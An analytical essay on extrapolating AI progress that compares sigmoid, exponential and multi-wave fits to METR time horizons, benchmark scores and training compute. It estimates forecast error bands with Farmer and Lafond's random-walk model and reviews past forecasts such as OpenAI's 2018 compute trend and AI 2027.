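Claude Opus 4.5 was already slightly above that. *How to game the METR plot* gives its horizon on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR published the result in December 2025, just after Ge and colleagues' data end. The fit gives the longest horizons so much weight that including this one model could have moved the inflection point considerably. But the interval is too wide for the result to refute the curve.

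METR measured later models on its enlarged task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as Ge and colleagues' paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, well above this adjusted ceiling. But the uncertainty interval for that estimate extends down to about five hours, and excluding the public tasks lowers the central estimate to about seven. Using other reasonable success curves lowers the estimate by up to 35%, and capping all task lengths at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

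Part of this uncertainty comes from the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about 3x of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within 4x. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon near or beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, which makes a seven-hour ceiling much less plausible. Three models in a row are now above the sigmoid, so its simple version is very probably wrong, even though the three results share some errors.

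The two-part model has not been properly tested, because its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026 and METR's latest published horizon is from May. Both forecasts were probably too low before then. Starting from GPT-5's 214-minute horizon on the enlarged task set, doubling every seven months gives about ten hours by July, but Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of roughly 12 hours in February. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks is some evidence for a later slowdown.

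*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the Pennsylvania paper first in a list of failed predictions that growth would level off, ahead of official solar power forecasts. The curve did fail, but the listing is less fair to the paper, which offered the curve as an alternative worth considering. The curve's failure also supports the paper's claim that such fits are fragile, though that claim applies to sigmoids at least as much as to exponentials.

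METR's chart would be slow to reveal a ceiling, too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals around the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. If progress stopped tomorrow, the horizons alone could take a similar time to show the change. In Moss's analysis, a curve that levels off fitted METR's task results about as well as three curves that don't.

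### Adding more S-curves

One S-curve can't describe a field that has had several booms. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, therefore add up several:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has its own height aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. Jin and colleagues fitted three waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in mid-2024 and fades around 2035–2040 unless a new breakthrough comes first. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers gave similar dates. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

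The three-wave model fits the cumulative count with an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.945 for an exponential. But a cumulative count can only rise, which makes it smooth and easy to fit, and the model has ten parameters. A log-periodic power law, a curve that analysts use for financial bubbles, fitted the count almost exactly as well.

The data also end before the third wave's midpoint, when it is only about 42% complete, so the estimated ceiling should be unstable, and Jin and colleagues' results show that it is. They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. The sum of those three curves matches the curve for the total almost perfectly in the past, and both give about 770 systems in 2023. But the three curves level off at a combined 1,255 systems, while the curve for the total levels off at 1,743, almost 40% higher.

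A larger problem is that a sum of S-curves cannot predict a wave that has not yet begun. On the fitted curve, the deep-learning wave accounts for about 6 of the 66 systems in 2000. Someone who had described the first two waves perfectly at that time would have forecast a final total of 79 systems, a tenth of the number in 2023.

Modis calculates that S-curves follow each other most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%, a rule that could be used to date the next wave. In Jin and colleagues' fit, the third wave was 2.9% complete when the second reached 90% in 2009, but the second was only 1.4% complete when the first reached 90%. If the rule held for the third wave, a fourth would be 3% complete in 2034. The rule doesn't predict the fourth wave's height, so it can't be used to estimate how much the total would grow.

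Jin and colleagues don't say when a fourth wave would start. Their forecast is therefore hard to refute, because if growth continues past 2040, anyone could attribute it to a new wave. To make the forecast testable, they would have to define a new wave in advance. The definition matters because Ge and colleagues treat reasoning models as a separate technology, while others could call them a continuation of deep learning.

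The number of well-known systems is also only loosely related to capability. If developers concentrate their money on fewer, larger models, that number can level off while the best systems keep improving.

### When the test runs out of questions

A benchmark score has a ceiling of 100% whatever happens to capability. Under Epoch AI's formula for expected scores, steadily rising capability produces a logistic curve in the score. The curve's inflection point is the date when the best model reaches 50%.

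Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, went through nearly the whole curve in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

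Those two scores imply that the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grew about 1.6x a month on average. At a constant pace, the score would have been 26% after four months, 70% after eight and 94% after twelve. On a chart, progress would seem to speed up and then almost stop, even though capability on Epoch AI's scale had risen steadily. A sigmoid fitted halfway through could have predicted the score correctly without showing how good AI would become at mathematics.

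The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Mistakes in a test can also create a false ceiling. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

If capability reached a ceiling, new models would stop improving on several sound tests at once, while many problems on those tests remained unsolved. Lewis's point about the choice of vertical axis applies to levelling off as much as to acceleration, so changing the scale can make such a ceiling harder to see. A claim about a ceiling is therefore clearer if it refers to specific tasks, for example that no model will ever complete half of all seven-hour programming tasks.

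Time horizons have no 100% limit, but METR can measure them only up to the length of its longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. If a model passes almost every task, its estimated horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%, can be far longer than any task in the set, and a few more successes can change the estimate by many hours. The same results can therefore look like a ceiling on a chart of success rates, which flatten near 100%, and like an acceleration on a chart of time horizons.

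## How extrapolations have fared and how wide their error bands should be

Extrapolations can be badly wrong even when growth is far from a ceiling. Growth varies from year to year, forecasters estimate its average rate from a few years of data, and the growth law itself may change. Studies of older technologies measure the first two sources of error well, and the short record of AI forecasts includes several examples of the third.

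### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm, its value in year t is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The same equation with a positive drift can describe compute or revenue. Without shocks, growth would be exactly exponential.

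Shocks in this model are permanent. After an unusually good year, the forecaster extends the trend from the higher level, whereas someone who fits a straight line to the logarithms expects the next value to fall back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods.

A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the drift and adds it once for each year ahead. After τ years, the forecast error has a variance of

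σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, since the variances of independent shocks add. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and the same error enters the forecast every year, so the accumulated error after τ years has variance τ²σ²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

Suppose σ is 0.3, so growth in a typical year is about a third above trend or a quarter below it. With ten yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × 7.5 = 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.82. A 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or 1.35 on the log scale, and e^1.35 is 3.9. The band therefore runs from about a quarter of the forecast to four times it.

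The table shows how many times too high or too low the forecast could be within the 90% band, for σ = 0.3.

| Years ahead | With 3 yearly changes | With 10 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 26 | 9.1 |

Doubling σ squares every factor in the table, so 3.9 becomes 15. The forecaster usually has to estimate σ from the same few years, and that added uncertainty raises 3.9 to about 4.5.

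### Tests on older technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from many past dates and comparing them with later data. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost.

The errors grew with forecast length about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that part of each shock carries over into the next year, so good years tend to follow good years. This correction widens the band in the five-year example from a factor of 3.9 to about 5.8. They chose the size of the carry-over to fit the errors, so some agreement was guaranteed, but a single value worked for almost every forecast length.

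Even a forecast based on a long, steady trend has a wide error band. The cost of solar panels had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected that to continue. Their formula still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The tests probably make such forecasts look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which trends would last. AI forecasts have a similar selection problem, because few people extrapolate trends in technologies that have stopped improving.

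A σ of 0.3 may also be too small for AI. In the same data, technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship in two ways, which give a σ of about 0.5 or 0.7 for something that changes by 2.5x a year, as new AI computing capacity does. The five-year band would then extend by a factor of 8.5 or 25. They fitted the relationship to falling costs, so it may not hold for growing quantities, but it is a reason to measure σ for each AI trend instead of assuming a small value.

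Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasting to compare six laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced, was the most accurate. It did slightly better than the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. The choice of law mattered far less than the differences between technologies.

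The two laws gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially. If total production rises by a constant factor each year, a cost that falls with production also falls with time. The forecasts would diverge only if production growth slowed. AI has the same ambiguity, since forecasts of capability based on the date and those based on compute should agree until compute growth slows.

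A law that combined time and production fitted past costs well but gave large, inconsistent errors on later costs, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another law with an extra parameter did worse than simpler laws on long forecasts. The same could happen to superexponential curves, which also have an extra parameter.

### When the growth law changes

In the random-walk model, growth varies around a constant average. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in their trends, and the measured errors include the effect of those breaks. The corrected band therefore allows for ordinary changes of pace, but not for growth that keeps speeding up or slowing down as the quantity gets larger.

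In the earlier example of a quantity that starts out tripling every year, the exponential forecast for year five is 243, and a factor of 3.9 either way gives a band from 63 to 940. A growth exponent of 0.9 gives 80, which is inside the band, but an exponent of 1.1 gives 2,900, which is outside it. After nine years, both results are far outside the band. These misses can happen even if the forecaster estimated σ and μ perfectly.

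One way to allow for a changing growth law is to let the drift wander too. If it changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of s, the extra variance after τ years is

s²·τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

This grows roughly as the cube of τ, because an early change in the drift affects every later year. With s = 0.1, the band in the example widens from 3.9 to 6.2 at five years, and from 9.1 to 50 at ten. Farmer and Lafond mention that a varying drift can make errors grow faster than τ², although they found no strong sign of this in their data. The choice of s makes explicit a judgement about whether AI growth is as stable as the cost of chemicals.

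### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI gave no dated forecast, but it thought nobody should be confident that the trend would end soon, and that growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

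OpenAI concluded that absolute limits were far away, partly because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But a $5 million bill that grows tenfold each year reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years. Two months later, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

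OpenAI's compute trend did not last. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 gives about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³, so the extrapolation was about 280 times too high.

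The size of the miss depends heavily on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's current estimate is more than 200 times lower. On current estimates, the record for training compute in May 2018 was 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and it doubled about five times by the release of GPT-3, whereas OpenAI's figures imply less than one doubling. OpenAI's trend would have predicted seven doublings, which overestimates compute by a factor of only four.

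Either way, the forecast growth rate was too high, and the error grew with time. On current estimates, growth had already paused when OpenAI published its chart, but the chart didn't show the pause because its last data point was too high.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4x to 5x a year, starting from GPT-3, would have predicted the largest models of 2023. At those rates, a record model should have used 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ in December, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

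Epoch AI calls this apparent success for the exponential a retrodiction, because it had estimated the growth rate from data that included both models. If it had used only data from before GPT-3, it would have estimated growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models or 6.9x for the largest ones.

The table shows what a forecaster could have predicted for March 2023 from different starting points and growth rates.

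| Starting point | Growth per year | Forecast, FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in May 2018 | 11.5x, OpenAI's trend | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 60x too high |
| Record in early September 2019 | 5x | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8x too low |
| Record in November 2019 | 5x | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2x | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6x too low |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.9x | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x too high |

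The forecasts in the second and third rows use the same growth rate and start only two months apart. Between those two dates, DeepMind's AlphaStar raised the record sharply, and the random-walk method carries the whole jump into the forecast. When single records are this uneven, starting from a fitted trend or the average of several recent models is safer.

Of the forecasts in the last two rows, one is too high and the other too low. Averaging their growth rates on a log scale gives 4.7x a year and a forecast of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to GPT-4. Some of that accuracy is luck, but a forecaster in 2020 had no good reason to prefer either rate, and the average would have produced a smaller error than either one alone.

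### METR's seven-month doubling

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model on the chart, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged task set. Doubling every seven months from there would give horizons of 2.4 hours in November 2025 and 3.3 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released in those months, have horizons of 5.3 and about 12 hours.

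The forecast was therefore 3.7 times too low after one year. With σ = 0.3 and six years of data, the 90% band one year ahead extends by a factor of only 1.7. Measurement error widens this to about 2.7 if the starting and ending horizons are each uncertain by a factor of two either way. This wider band still excludes 12 hours, although it includes 5 hours, the lower end of Opus 4.6's own interval.

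METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had few recent models to go on. A doubling time of four months would have given 8 hours for February 2026, much closer to the result. The faster rate was already visible in the data, but anyone who preferred the longer record would have taken it for noise.

### AI 2027 and the grades its forecasters gave it

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, combined superexponential growth in time horizons with forecasts of revenue, compute and benchmark scores. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

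The quantities behind that average moved very differently:

- **Programming tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
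- **Time horizons.** METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had published.

The time-horizon forecast has two grades because the published curve contained an error. The forecast was clearly too fast when judged by that curve, which was the only one most readers saw. A run of the underlying model makes it nearly perfect, but the forecasters chose that run afterwards as one that represented the scenario's speed.

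A good grade after one year is also weak evidence for the superexponential part of the forecast, because different growth laws make nearly the same predictions over so short a period. AI Futures Project's typical run of the old model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while a run of its newer model, set to the same scenario speed, predicts about a year. METR's tasks are too short to distinguish between these two predictions.

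In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the 2025 compute predictions. The estimate also depends on the choice of average. In the first grading, averaging the separate predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

The scenario's revenue forecast for 2026 was much too low. It had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year, but Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The scenario was therefore too fast on programming tests and too slow on revenue, so speeding up or slowing down its whole timeline would not correct both errors.

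The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their predicted dates by more than the time that has passed. Their timelines lengthened over 2025 and then shortened. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Such large revisions are reasonable when the evidence is thin, but they show how wide the original error bands should have been.

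### Surveys and expert estimates

Groups of forecasters have made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. According to AI Futures Project, they also predicted about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue.

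Averaging survey answers can cancel out one person's odd opinions, but not a belief most participants share. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were about three times too low for decades. They recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, whose errors are easier to check.

Expert models can fail in the same way when one input matters more than the rest. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an earlier forecast of advanced AI by Ajeya Cotra. Alexander thinks Cotra came close on company spending and the falling price of computing, but assumed algorithms would improve 30% a year when the real figure was 200%.

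Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243, so the forecast underestimated the gain from that input alone by a factor of 65. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and had said she was least sure of this input. Several smaller errors went in the same direction and added to the large one.

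The 2018 forecasts of AI compute and the 2025 forecasts of programming test scores were too fast, while forecasts of algorithmic progress, time horizons and revenue were too slow. These cases are too few and too close together in time to support a general correction. Adjusting the 2025 forecasts to expect a slowdown, based on the 2018 error, would have made them worse.

### Choosing where the data start

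In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated drift depends on only two values:

μ = (last value − first value)/m

A compound growth rate depends only on the first and last values, because every value in between cancels out. Choosing a different first year therefore changes the whole forecast, and an unusual first or last year has a large effect. Fitting a line through all the points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

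The choice of first year can greatly change an estimate of compute growth. OpenAI's estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months came from data that began with AlexNet, just as researchers were starting to train large networks on graphics chips, and ended with AlphaGo Zero. When OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years in that period. Epoch AI's 2022 study, which covered 2010 to 2022, found growth of 4x a year, or a doubling every six months.

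In METR's data, by contrast, the trend across the most recent models predicted the next year better than the trend across the full record did. Extrapolating METR's growth rates since 2019 and since 2024 gives time horizons that differ about a hundredfold after three years.

Fitting a trend to a short window of data picks up real changes quickly but makes it easier to mistake noise for a change. Both have happened in AI. For ordinary technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window to 16 years, so old data were still worth using. Unless there is a specific reason to think the old data no longer apply, a forecaster should run the extrapolation from several starting dates and treat the spread as part of the uncertainty. That reason should come from outside the trend data, such as a new training method, and the forecaster should write it down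 before checking which starting date gives the answer they prefer.

### Putting a forecast together

Several growth laws can fit the same AI data, so a forecast should include more than one. In the example of a quantity that starts by tripling, if growth exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 get equal weight, the arithmetic mean of the three five-year forecasts is over 1,000, and most of that comes from the hyperbolic forecast, with exponent 1.1. The geometric mean is about 380.

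Combining the whole error bands is better than averaging the central values. With equal weights on the three laws, σ = 0.3 and ten years of data for each, the combined 90% band runs from about 33 to 6,800, compared with 63 to 940 for the exponential alone. Equal weights are arbitrary, but giving the other two laws no weight is a stronger assumption.

Agreement between methods should narrow the error band only to the extent that their errors are independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Moore's and Wright's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If two forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls by only 5%.

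AI Futures Project now combines three methods, which extrapolate time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three give similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo treats as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs, and all three methods use the same model of how compute and algorithms grow. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

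A simplified version of the third method shows how much such a date depends on the estimate of the current speed-up. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current speed-up were only 1.04x, close to his lower bound, the same calculation would give nearly four years.

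Out-of-sample tests would help to choose between the laws, but AI series are too short for thorough ones. With T yearly values and a window of m changes, the number of possible hindcasts is

(T − m − 1)(T − m)/2

METR's chart provides roughly eight yearly values since 2019. With a five-year window, these allow only three forecasts, none more than two years ahead. Forecasters can use more frequent data, but forecasts made a few months apart share most of their errors. They must therefore use estimates of long-run error from other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did.

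One accurate prediction does little to show which growth law is right. Epoch AI's predicted date for Anthropic overtaking OpenAI was off by only a few months, even though the growth rates behind it were wrong. The population hyperbola of 1960 still looked accurate forty years later. Forecasters should score the growth rates behind a prediction as well as the predicted value or date.

The variance formula gives a rough limit on how far to extrapolate. Once the forecast is longer than the data, error in the estimated growth rate accounts for more than half of the variance, and the band widens quickly. Detailed data on new AI computing capacity cover about four years. With σ = 0.3, the 90% band four years ahead runs from a quarter of the central forecast to four times it, before allowing for a change in the growth law. Beyond four years, a forecaster would do better to reason from limits on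 money, power and factories than to continue the curve.

Finally, a forecaster should say in advance what results would lead them to change the model. If the exponential model is correct, its σ is well measured and shocks are independent, growth has a 1 in 400 chance of falling below the one-year 90% band two years in a row. Two such misses would be a good reason to drop the exponential or look for a break in the trend.

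Small differences between growth laws will not produce such a clear signal soon. If new computing capacity starts out growing 2.5x a year, it rises 23-fold in four years with an exponent of 0.9, 39-fold with 1, and 96-fold with 1.1. All three are within the exponential's four-year band. Evidence about causes could arrive sooner, for example if memory makers delayed their new factories or AI research sped up at a laboratory that had stopped adding staff and chips.
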